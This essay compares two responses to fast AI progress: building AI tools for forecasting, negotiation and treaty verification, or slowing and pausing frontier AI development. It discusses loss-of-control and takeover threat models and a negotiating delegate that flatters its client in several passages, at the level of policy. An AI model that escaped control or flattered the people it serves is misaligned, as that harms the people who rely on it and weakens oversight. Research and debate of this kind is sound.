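# Using AI to improve governance versus slowing AI development

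## What are the two strategies, and why does the choice arise?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems become markedly more capable within months, while the laws, agencies and international agreements that might govern them take years to change. Two strategies for dealing with this mismatch have organised support. One is to speed up governance by building AI tools that help people foresee problems, reach agreements and reform institutions sooner. The other is to slow or temporarily stop the development of the most capable AI, so that institutions and safety research can catch up. Supporters of both strategies often worry about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them.

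### The gap in speed

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers collect software tasks, record or estimate how long each takes a human expert, and have AI agents attempt them. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which they predict it will succeed at a chosen rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard tasks are for people, and an agent with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

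METR's original data, from March 2025, showed that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, as METR (2026) noted when it revised its method. The pace has since risen to one doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

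The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI from a major jurisdiction, in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlies ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were due to start that month, but an amending law of July 2026 moved them to December 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products such as machinery now start in August 2028.

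If task length doubles every four months, it will double six times, a 64-fold rise, in the two years between the act's entry into force and its enforcement against general-purpose models. At the older seven-month pace, the rise is still about elevenfold. The sixteen-month postponement of the hiring and credit rules allows four doublings at the faster pace. This comparison is crude, since a well-drafted law can cover models that its drafters never saw, but it shows roughly how much can change between a rule's first draft and its first use.

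METR's time horizons are much less certain than the rate at which they are growing. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For long tasks, the human times are mostly estimates. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

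Real work inside the laboratories also looks messier than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used company data to work out the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. The result was about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's curve would predict.

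That is a serious correction, but it does not close the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI is assessing its own product here. But even if Naam is entirely right about the levels, the estimated success rates rose this much in the same seven months in which the European Union postponed its high-risk rules.

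*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress was weaker on work that required judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on whether its code runs, because a program can check that, but nobody has such a check for the quality of a research direction.

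This weakness affects both strategies. It slows recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. It also limits AI tools for governance, which would most need to be good at judgments that no program can check, such as whether a treaty clause is wise.

In the United States, even measuring AI depends on the companies that make it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Each company decides what outsiders may see until there are rules for independent audits, which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*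 (2026) describes as taking shape slowly through state laws, agreements with the White House and disputes in Congress.

### Governance tools and slowdowns

Governance tools are AI systems built to help people forecast, deliberate, negotiate, verify agreements, make policy or run public institutions. They fall into three groups.

Tools for knowing help people anticipate events and weigh evidence. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). An AI assistant could help decision-makers understand a fast-moving situation and so avoid a catastrophic mistake.

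Tools for agreeing help groups find terms they can all accept. Forethought's example is automated negotiation between laboratories or nations. This category also includes verification, which lets parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, and many agreements fail because they lack verification.

Unlike the other families of tools, tools for running institutions do part of the government's own work, such as analysing a policy, drafting a rule or handling an application. An official can ignore a forecasting tool's output, but an error in a system that handles applications directly affects the applicant.

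A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which developers produce more capable AI, whether one company makes it or many governments do. It too comes in three kinds:

- A moratorium, or pause, is a complete stop to a defined kind of AI development, for a set time or until certain conditions hold.
- Pacing controls when developers may build AI above a given level of capability. Checkpoints, waiting periods and limits on inputs such as computing power all do this without a full stop.
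- Delayed release means that a developer finishes a model and keeps it from the public for a while. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, whose full version it published about nine months after announcing it.

People often confuse delaying a model's release, pacing frontier development and pausing it outright. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, treats pacing and pausing as separate options, either of which laboratories or governments could choose. Delayed release is the weakest of the three, because a laboratory that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one. Internal use is already heavy. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

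### Where the ideas come from

Both strategies derive from differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which are risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He suggested influencing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against advanced nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could use it to attack. This approach does not require preventing a dangerous technology for ever, because even a modest delay helps if it lets the defence arrive first.

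He returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and it circulated for years among a fairly small group of readers. In 2022 Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, most of them then at or near Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a preprint that was, to their knowledge, the first academic article to set out the principle in full. They distinguish three kinds of technology that can lower the risk from another technology. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one. A defensive technology reduces the harm the dangerous one can do, without changing it. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk, as low-emission energy does in place of coal. Most governance tools are defensive in this sense. A better forecasting system, for example, may leave a government better prepared for what a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time) can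 do, without changing the model itself.

The principle works only if someone can predict what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. They also see merit in defining "technology" to include methods and the design of institutions. A better way to run a legislature would then count as a protective technology, and one could ask whether it will arrive before the dangerous ones.

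In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the accelerating half of the idea the slogan "d/acc", where the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He was responding to the "effective accelerationists", who want all technology to advance faster. Buterin wanted to speed up the technologies that favour defenders over attackers and do not concentrate power. He did not rule out slowing development, and in a January 2025 sequel he discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power steeply for a year or two if the danger became acute.

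Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes Forethought's programme as d/acc specialised to AI, or equally as differential technological development without the slowing half. The appendices also use the term "differential AI development" for applying the whole idea within AI, by limiting the most dangerous capabilities and speeding up the most protective ones. Forethought thinks slowing belongs in the portfolio, but finds it less promising and less neglected than speeding up.

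The AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit laboratory founded by the internet security pioneer Peter Eckersley, turned the principle into a research programme aimed at institutions. The institute argues that because reducing existential risk benefits everybody, a failure to reduce it is a failure of social coordination, so better public deliberation and global coordination should lower the risk. It works on making AI systems and institutions easier to govern, enabling larger groups to cooperate, and preserving people's capacity to decide for themselves.

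Its best-known tool, Talk to the City, groups long written survey answers by viewpoint and gives each group a chatbot that represents its views. A policymaker can then question something like a simulated citizens' assembly. The institute planned to apply existing models and not to work on making models more powerful. It warned that language models were not yet reliable enough for some uses, and proposed to start with small experiments.

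The idea went further in fiction than in any programme. A prize-winning entry in a 2022 worldbuilding contest run by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, describes a world in which governance improves before advanced AI arrives. Chinese provinces begin to automate their administration in 2024. Some combine AI policy analysis with prediction markets, in which people bet on a policy's effects, and the results are good enough that other governments compete to copy them. In 2038, military AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea nearly start a war. By then governments are competent enough to respond well, and in 2040 they merge all leading AI projects into one international effort and suppress advanced research outside it.

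In the story, the tools bring about a slowdown because reformed institutions recognise the danger and use their new competence to restrict AI. The author doubted that the real world would be so lucky, and conceded that work on governance might help a great deal by 2070 but might help very little by 2030. In the story, the treaty comes sixteen years after the first reforms.

The slowdown idea has a shorter public history. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading ones did. By September 2026 some of the laboratories were making a version of the argument themselves. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its development of the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Both companies had suspended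 some of their own work that summer. Zvi reports that in November Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, went further and called for a pause until alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and security were in a much better state.

### What the choice turns on

The choice depends largely on how large the risk is and how soon it could arrive. Christiano sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones treats that view as an outlier even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom think such extremes are more likely to be a few years away. Many people outside the field dispute the premises. If the risk is small, a slowdown gives up the benefits of AI for little in return, while governance tools might be worth building anyway. If the risk is large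 and near, the case for a slowdown is stronger, and it is more doubtful that any tool could change an institution in time.

Whether tools arrive in time depends partly on the software and partly on the people who would have to use it. Models improve so fast that a tool can be obsolete before an agency finishes buying it. Forethought gives the example of older translation programs, which deep learning replaced, but argues that even a brief head start can be very valuable at a crucial moment. That may be true of a negotiating aid during a crisis, but it is less plausible for a tool that can't be used until a legislature changes its procedures.

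A slowdown works only if developers and governments keep to it. When one developer stops, another can take its customers and staff, and a government that restrains its own companies will want to know what its rivals are doing. People who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about slowing it down. Some think a slowdown could be verified and enforced, while others think it would only give the lead to whoever ignores it.

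Pursuing one strategy could also hinder the other. Both need skilled people and political attention, which are in short supply. AI tools for governance could speed up AI development by attracting investment or by automating research that spills over into AI itself. Forethought expects this effect to be very small for tools such as automated negotiation and possibly significant for tools that automate research. A slowdown, in turn, could hold back the stronger models that better tools would run on. How much it did so would depend on its design. A moratorium on training new frontier models would leave existing models in use. The AI Objectives Institute planned its work around existing models, but tools that need better judgment than those models have would be delayed.

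## Why build AI tools for governance instead of waiting or slowing down?

Most governance tools will probably exist one day whether or not anyone makes a special effort to build them, so the case for starting now is about timing. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt set it out in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which they wrote for Forethought in March 2025. They make four claims:

1. Some applications of AI reduce the risk of catastrophe.
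2. People can make those applications arrive sooner.
3. While AI is advancing quickly, arriving even slightly sooner can matter a great deal.
4. One group can usually begin the work without anybody else's agreement.

They conclude that many more people who work on existential risk should build such applications or prepare to use them.

It is unclear whether AI will be able to advise on a problem, such as cheap destructive technology, before it can cause that problem. The researcher Lukas Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, therefore favours speeding up AI's ability to give such advice. He also thinks one of the best arguments against working on the hard questions today is that AI systems will probably be better at analysing policy in a few years, so perhaps people should wait until then.

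### What the tools would do

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt start by observing that people handle a new problem better if they see it coming and have good ideas about what to do. They also observe that groups often miss an outcome every member would prefer, because each member has reasons to act differently. Their example is AI development, where going slowly enough to be confident of safety may be extremely difficult even if everyone would benefit. The table gives one use for each tool they propose for these problems.

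| Tool | Example of its use |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | Two rival governments consult a system whose record they both trust, and so begin talks with similar expectations about a new technology. |
| Fact-checking | One AI system rates others for truthfulness, which helps people decide which of them to rely on. |
| AI for philosophy | An assistant helps people think through a moral question before they make a decision that they cannot reverse. |
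| Automated negotiation | A system takes in confidential information from many parties and looks for a deal that suits them all when time is short. |
| Treaty verification | An AI arms inspector examines a secret site and reports only whether its owner is keeping the treaty. |
| Structured transparency | A monitor looks for people using AI to build weapons, while everyone else's activity stays private. |

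They add tools aimed at particular dangers, such as software that automates AI safety research or screens for pandemic viruses. Most of these are not governance tools, but the case for the whole programme also relies on them.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden says he thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because the vast majority of powerful people do not want a takeover but many underestimate the danger. His own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected powerful people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger.

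That is one person's subjective probability, and it depends on people acting on what they know. Two labs may agree that racing is dangerous and still race, because neither can check what the other is doing. Better forecasts alone would not stop them, so much of the benefit would have to come from the tools for negotiation and verification.

### The design sketches

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes nineteen possible tools in five groups. The tools would help people judge what to trust, make personal decisions, understand their strategic situation, coordinate with others, and share sensitive information safely. Forethought presents them as early ideas and expects the products worth building may look quite different.

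The first group, which Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) covers in detail, includes an extension of the community notes on the social network X. Readers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and X displays a note if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Under the proposal, one AI system would write notes for pages anywhere on the internet, and another would predict whether a broad range of readers would find each note helpful, so that the note could appear before a false claim spread. Readers' actual ratings would then help check the predictions.

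Forethought estimates that a note on a short post would take about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and cost between one and ten cents, or at most a thousandth of a cent per reader if ten thousand people read it. A related tool, which would highlight misleading rhetoric in whatever a person reads, might need five model calls per sentence, or three million tokens for an hour's reading. That would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. Forethought concludes that this could be worthwhile for important or widely read texts, but that most people could not afford to run the tool all the time.

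A reliability tracker would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the claims with primary sources and the predictions with what happened, and check whether the person kept the promises on time. Forethought suggests using a weighted average over the plausible interpretations of statements that are too vague to score directly. The largest effect might be on public figures themselves, who would have more reason to be honest if lying damaged their public record.

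Two further designs are more directly relevant to governments and treaties. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI auditor that two organisations hire together. They agree on the questions it should answer. It then examines one organisation's confidential data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. Both organisations receive its answers and its assessment of whether it had proper access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operator then deletes the data. Two AI laboratories could use such an auditor to check that neither was training a model they had agreed not to train.

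The same article proposes software that would compare a public institution's statements with its internal records and flag contradictions. Forethought suggests this could prevent cases like the British Post Office scandal, in which the Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Overworked oversight bodies could use a simple version on records they can already obtain, but continuous access to an institution's files might need new legislation. The auditor is harder to build because a treaty would require it to be extremely reliable even when one party was trying to deceive it.

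### Four ways to bring a tool forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt identify four ways to make an AI application arrive sooner, which cover nearly all the main inputs. They leave out learning algorithms and, in most cases, model architectures, because advances in these are usually too general to favour one application over another.

An AI negotiator illustrates how the levers work. In Forethought's sketch, each party has an AI delegate that studies the party's documents and asks about its priorities. The delegates negotiate through a neutral mediating system, which searches for agreements that every party would like. Each side can give this system confidential information without it being passed on to the others.

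**Data and task evaluation.** Developers of AI negotiation tools need examples of good negotiation, but real high-stakes talks are mostly secret. Developers could pay experienced negotiators to work through realistic cases and record their reasoning. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* recommends collecting such data early, because the work takes human time that more AI labour may not reduce.

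The developer also needs a way to score the results. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won. Negotiation has no such rules, but a developer could invent practice cases in which each side has a fixed list of private priorities. The developer would then know which deals were good for everyone and could measure how close the negotiator came to them. This score would leave out much of what matters in real talks, such as whether a government could persuade its voters to accept the deal.

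Scaffolding is software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Post-training is further training after a model's main training run, often to improve particular skills. For the negotiator, scaffolding would make each delegate check with its client on important questions and would keep confidential positions separate. Post-training would have to teach the delegate to serve its client's real interests instead of telling the client what it wants to hear. Forethought calls this an unsolved problem.

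The next generation of models may make much of this work unnecessary. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it can still be worthwhile, for instance if it speeds up the production of better training data.

**Allocation of compute.** A negotiator with more computing power can examine more possible agreements and assess what each potential coalition would think of them. Ten countries can form 1,013 different coalitions of two or more members, so testing a thousand draft agreements on each would take about a million assessments, far more than any team of diplomats could manage. Compute also affects how fast the negotiation tool improves. As AI systems do more of the research and development, whoever decides what they work on will increasingly determine which applications advance. Persuading an AI company or a government to reserve compute for negotiation could then achieve more than writing any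 part of the software.

Even a capable AI negotiator helps only if people are willing to use it. Developers can encourage adoption by improving the interface, earning a reputation for neutrality, adding privacy protections and helping institutions prepare. A foreign ministry is unlikely to enter its fallback position into a system that a rival might read, and Forethought concedes that the security needed for high-stakes use is not possible today. It suggests starting with low-stakes negotiations, such as choosing an office thermostat setting, and expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business.

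The biggest barriers to using AI negotiators are probably institutional. A company could try one on a minor supply contract this year, but a ministry would first need security approval, new procedures and some confidence that the other side's officials would accept the process.

The most important intervention also changes over time. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought revisited tools for finding out what is true. It judged that the quality of the underlying models had been the main obstacle two years earlier but had since become much less of one, while lack of development effort had become a bigger obstacle. Forethought was fairly confident that people could build several very useful tools with existing models but had not done so.

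As AI does more of the development work, Forethought expects the main obstacles to become compute, public trust and a lack of reliable ways to check answers. People can eventually check a forecast against events, but they have no such test for a clarification of a difficult concept, which may satisfy readers without making anything clearer. METR had the same difficulty with open-ended research tasks.

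### How a few months could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think fashionable or obviously profitable applications may be brought forward by only weeks or a few months. The gain could be many months or even years for applications that are less profitable, harder to imagine or held up by other constraints. They do not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades.

Suppose that in month 24 AI systems become able to fabricate military intelligence convincing enough to start an international crisis. A tool that reliably exposes the fabrications is due in month 27, which leaves governments unprotected for three months. If developers finish the tool four months early, it arrives in month 23, a month before the danger begins.

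The three-month lag would also be larger than it sounds. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, so defenders would begin with a tool built for weaker systems than the ones they faced.

Nobody would know the dates so precisely. Suppose the best estimate is still that the tool will arrive three months after the danger, but the error in that estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of six months. The tool then has a 31% chance of arriving first. Bringing it forward by four months raises the chance to 57%. With a standard deviation of twelve months, the same change raises it from 40% to 53%, so a small head start helps less when the timing is less predictable.

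A tool also cannot arrive before there are models good enough to run it. If suitable models appear only in month 25, no amount of data, scaffolding or publicity will make the tool available in month 23. The best possible effort would cut the unprotected period from three months to one, and only delaying the dangerous capability could remove the last month.

Slow adoption can also undo the gain. Suppose governments take a year to test, buy and install the tool after its release. They would have it in use in month 39 without the special effort and in month 35 with it, both long after month 24. Reducing exposure by four months is still worthwhile, but the tool would be in use before month 24 only if someone also shortened that year-long process.

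### Why not slow the dangerous capability?

Delaying the fabrication capability from month 24 to month 28 would reverse the order just as well. In their appendices for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give two reasons for usually speeding up the protective tool instead.

One argument for building these tools is that speeding up beneficial applications is more cooperative than slowing AI down. Many people are sincerely trying to advance powerful technologies, and delays have real downsides, so anyone who tries to slow these technologies down is working against others. Proponents think nearly everybody would support faster progress on beneficial applications, even people with very different priorities.

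This is plausible for a better forecasting system but less so for several of Forethought's own designs. A politician with a long list of broken promises has good reason to oppose a reliability tracker. Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack such ratings and perhaps build rival ones, and it lists lawsuits among the practical problems. Public institutions may also resist software that compares their statements with their files. Some people will oppose tools that redistribute power or embarrass them, including some of the tools that might improve governance most.

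In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests that people may be more willing to invest in a new way of finding the truth while they still expect it to support their beliefs, and may oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them. If he is right, opposition to AI tools will be weakest before they are good enough to produce unwelcome results, which is another reason to start building them early.

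Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's other reason is that speeding up a tool is easier than slowing AI down. Slowing AI tends to require wide agreement, because it takes only one developer to make a breakthrough, and if someone discourages a developer or investor from pursuing a profitable idea, another may take it up. Forethought says of speeding up a tool that "you can just go and do it," without first getting wide agreement.

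But the same reasoning weakens the case for acceleration. If others would quickly replace a developer who stopped building something dangerous, others might also soon have built the protective tool that a concerned group funds. The effect of either decision depends on how much it changes when the technology arrives. Acceleration therefore has an advantage mainly where few others would have done the work.

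A project to build governance tools can be easy to start and still have only a small effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has an even chance of bringing one tool forward by a month, while a campaign for a slowdown has a one-in-twenty chance of delaying frontier AI by a year. The project would bring the tool forward by an expected 0.5 months, and the campaign would delay frontier AI by an expected 0.6 months. The campaign's delay would apply to many dangerous capabilities at once, but it would also postpone benefits and might hold back protective tools. Comparing the two options requires estimates of these effects, as well as of how easy each is to start.

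The number of people who must agree also depends on the tool. One minister can use a private forecasting assistant without anyone else's agreement. A fact-checking service needs many readers or the cooperation of large platforms. A system for verifying a treaty needs the consent of every government that submits to it, and a verified international slowdown would need much the same agreement. One team can still build a prototype alone, and a working prototype might make governments more willing to negotiate, though the team could not solve the problem without them.

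Forethought accepts that any harm a tool does by speeding up AI in general counts against building it.

### Would the tools arrive anyway?

The fourth claim brings back the most serious doubt about the second. If a tool is valuable, companies have a reason to build it. A firm negotiating a merger would pay for a better negotiator, and politicians would like to know which policies will be popular. In the appendices, Forethought divides this worry into three parts. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. They may cut back their own work when a charity or government funds the same work, so the total hardly changes. And automation may soon make today's expensive work cheap to repeat.

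Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that markets might take a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead could fall in the period when it matters. They also recommend choosing work that companies neglect or that AI will be slow to automate, such as projects that depend on human participants or biological experiments. A successful demonstration can also attract commercial funding that adds to the original effort.

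The reply works better for some governance tools than for others. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought itself thinks that investors probably already want better forecasting, so extra funding may add little beyond special data, such as that needed for models trained only on information from before a certain date. Researchers could test these models on past events whose outcomes the models had never seen. Tools for negotiation between companies will also attract investment. Forethought sees a greater need for public and philanthropic funding of confidential monitoring, because it may need large investments at the start while its benefits spread across society.

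The tools that companies neglect tend to be harder to build. Companies leave treaty verification alone partly because it has few customers and must meet a very high technical standard. A funder who chooses the tools the market is least likely to build will often end up with the projects least likely to be ready in time.

The remaining objection is that today's work will be obsolete before anyone needs it. Forethought advises aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, and favoring work that will survive a change of model. Developers can use a good collection of negotiation cases to train and test many generations of models, whereas scaffolding written around one model's weaknesses may be useless within months.

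In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden argues that developers who want their work to last should avoid problems that more compute will solve by default and problems that the industry already has reason to spend heavily on, such as making AI agents better in general. He favours experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when they cannot easily check the answer. He also likes using AI to write forecasting questions and determine their outcomes, which would produce large amounts of training data.

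Good benchmarks are attractive for the same reason, since researchers may spend years trying to improve their scores on them. They can also show AI companies and governments what a tool can do. Finnveden particularly wants to impress these two groups early because they will have the best access to the most advanced models and their decisions will matter most. But benchmarks are an imperfect way to favour protective uses, because training a model to do well on one task can make it better at others.

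None of this fully answers someone who would rather wait until AI can build the same tools for almost nothing. Waiting would save money, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt agree that it is sometimes sensible, but they object to it for tools that people may need sooner. Forethought makes the same point about a period of rapid automated research, when the order in which capabilities arrive could matter a great deal. Waiting is therefore a poor choice for a tool that must be working before a particular danger or negotiation, though it is reasonable for one that will be just as useful later.

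### How many people should do this?

In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential risk field should already be making such applications a focus. They could imagine more than half of the field working on related projects by the time the applications are very important.

Advocates of building AI tools for governance argue that AI systems will do a growing share of important work, so a person who helps direct them can influence far more labour than one who does research by hand. They also consider the area under-explored given its importance. People can work on many tools in parallel, whereas those who go into politics often compete for influence over a small number of decisions. AI is also advancing quickly, and those who enter a field early gain experience that is useful later.

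These are reasons for moving people into the area, but they do not produce the figure of 30%. Calculating a figure would require estimating how much good the first hundred people would do, how quickly the benefit would fall as more joined, and how that compares with what the same people would achieve elsewhere. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt publish no such calculation. The percentage also covers all their proposed applications, including automated safety research and pandemic monitoring, so it is not an estimate of how many people should build governance tools.

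Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's comparison with politics is weakest on adoption. Many teams can write negotiation software at once, but only a few officials can decide that a foreign ministry will use it. A programme that moved 30% of the field into building tools would soon need people who know how to persuade those officials. Those people would be competing for the same few positions of influence, the kind of competition Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hoped to avoid.

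## Why slow AI development, and what would the delay cost?

People working on governance tools mostly take the timing of dangerous AI as given and try to have protection ready by then. Advocates of a slowdown want dangerous AI to arrive later. They have to show that people would use the extra time well enough to justify the delay, which would also postpone whatever good advanced AI could do.

### Time at each stage

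Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was writing for himself, set out the basic argument in a March 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. Developers build AI in stages, using the systems from one stage to help make the next. Before each new stage, they need time to research how to keep its systems under control. If they don't have enough time, they will build something they cannot control. Once the systems are powerful enough, a single such failure could kill everyone or leave people permanently without power.

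AI can do much of the safety research, and Carlsmith thinks it should, because human researchers are few and slow. But the work would still take time. To use invented numbers, if people alone would need five years to make the next generation of AI safe, and AI assistance made them ten times faster, they would still need six months. If that generation were due in four months, they would finish two months too late, and AI assistance is probably also making it arrive sooner.

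Carlsmith points out that if people accept that some realistic courses of AI development end in such a disaster, and still refuse to slow down, they have no plan for surviving those courses. Opponents of slowing down can reply that no realistic course ends that way.

This argument supports being able to slow down more strongly than it supports slowing down today. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development on demand. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They expect the world to need the switch, but argue that people who doubt this should want it too, since the monitoring involved would also help against terrorists who misuse AI. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*,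 an article on the blog Noahpinion, recommends that the United States take milder precautions now, ones that would do little harm if the danger from automated AI research turns out to be overblown.

Institutions also need time to prepare for dangers that do not depend on AI escaping human control, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or rulers who use AI to entrench themselves. A slowdown would give governments more time, but it is unclear how much they need. A two-year slowdown would cover less than half the time the European Union needed for its rules on general-purpose models.

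Carlsmith also warns that extra time helps general preparation less reliably than it helps technical research. Researchers rarely lose what they have learned about alignment, whereas the distribution of power can get worse during a pause. It is also harder to tell when a society is ready than when a technical problem is solved. A two-year delay would help institutions only if people used the time to reform them.

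### The case for stopping altogether

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think slowing down is not nearly enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything) would almost certainly kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises their remedy as an indefinite global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They seem to want superintelligence eventually, but only after a very long delay in which people become intelligent enough to build it safely, perhaps through genetic engineering.

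They disagree with Carlsmith largely about how to use the time. He would spend it on alignment research, much of it automated. They think alignment is too hard for even the cleverest people alive, so they would enhance people first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the enhancements, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to solve alignment at the speed of a biological brain. Emulating a human brain in software might be quicker, but he thinks researchers are far from doing it, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

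Barnett and Scher also favour an eventual halt, lasting until the field has good reason to think it can resume without catastrophe, which they say could take decades. They rate the risk of loss of control as low under a halt and high under the present approach of leaving AI companies mostly alone, though these ratings are judgments rather than calculations. They acknowledge that a halt is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy, since people still have to decide what comes afterwards.

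They do not rely on protective technology, as Buterin's defensive acceleration would, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to build than to defend against. If that is right, a government with excellent forecasting and negotiating tools could see an attack coming and still be unable to stop it.

A ban lasting decades makes sense for someone who is nearly certain of disaster and expects safety research to go slowly. Carlsmith thinks nobody should be that confident. He supports serious work towards a slowdown, including an international one, but rejects the view that safety advocates should give up technical research and work only on a ban.

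### A race that need not be a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who accept the case for slowing AI development still dismiss the idea because they think rivals would race regardless. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that their ambition is oddly selective, since they will consider building a machine with almost godlike powers but regard coordinating a large number of humans as delusional.

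On the pessimistic view, AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith argues that the incentive to race could be weaker than this. In his example, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or go slowly. One government believes that the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%.

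To find the best choice, the government also has to put values on the outcomes. Suppose it values a world order it leads at 1, a shared order at 0.7, an order led by its rival at 0.4, and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has a 50% chance of getting there first. The table shows the government's expected value for each combination of choices.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
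| **Government goes slowly** | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| **Government rushes** | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If the government and its rival both go slowly, the government has a 90% chance of surviving with a shared order worth 0.7, for an expected value of 0.63. If only the government rushes, it has a 50% chance of an order worth 1, or 0.50. If only the rival rushes, the government has a 40% chance of an order worth 0.4, or 0.16. If both rush, the government's expected value is the average of 0.50 and 0.16, or 0.33.

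The government should therefore match its rival, going slowly if the rival goes slowly (0.63 versus 0.50) and rushing if the rival rushes (0.33 versus 0.16). If the rival sees its own position in the same way, it is stable for both countries to go slowly or for both to rush, because neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

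With these values, a government in a stag hunt should go slowly if it is more than about 57% confident that its rival will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it should rush even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Even 57% confidence is hard to reach. If the outcome depended on five developers, each 90% likely to hold back independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so is only 59%. Carlsmith notes that predictions can also be self-fulfilling. A government that announces that its rival is bound to race gives the rival a reason to do so.

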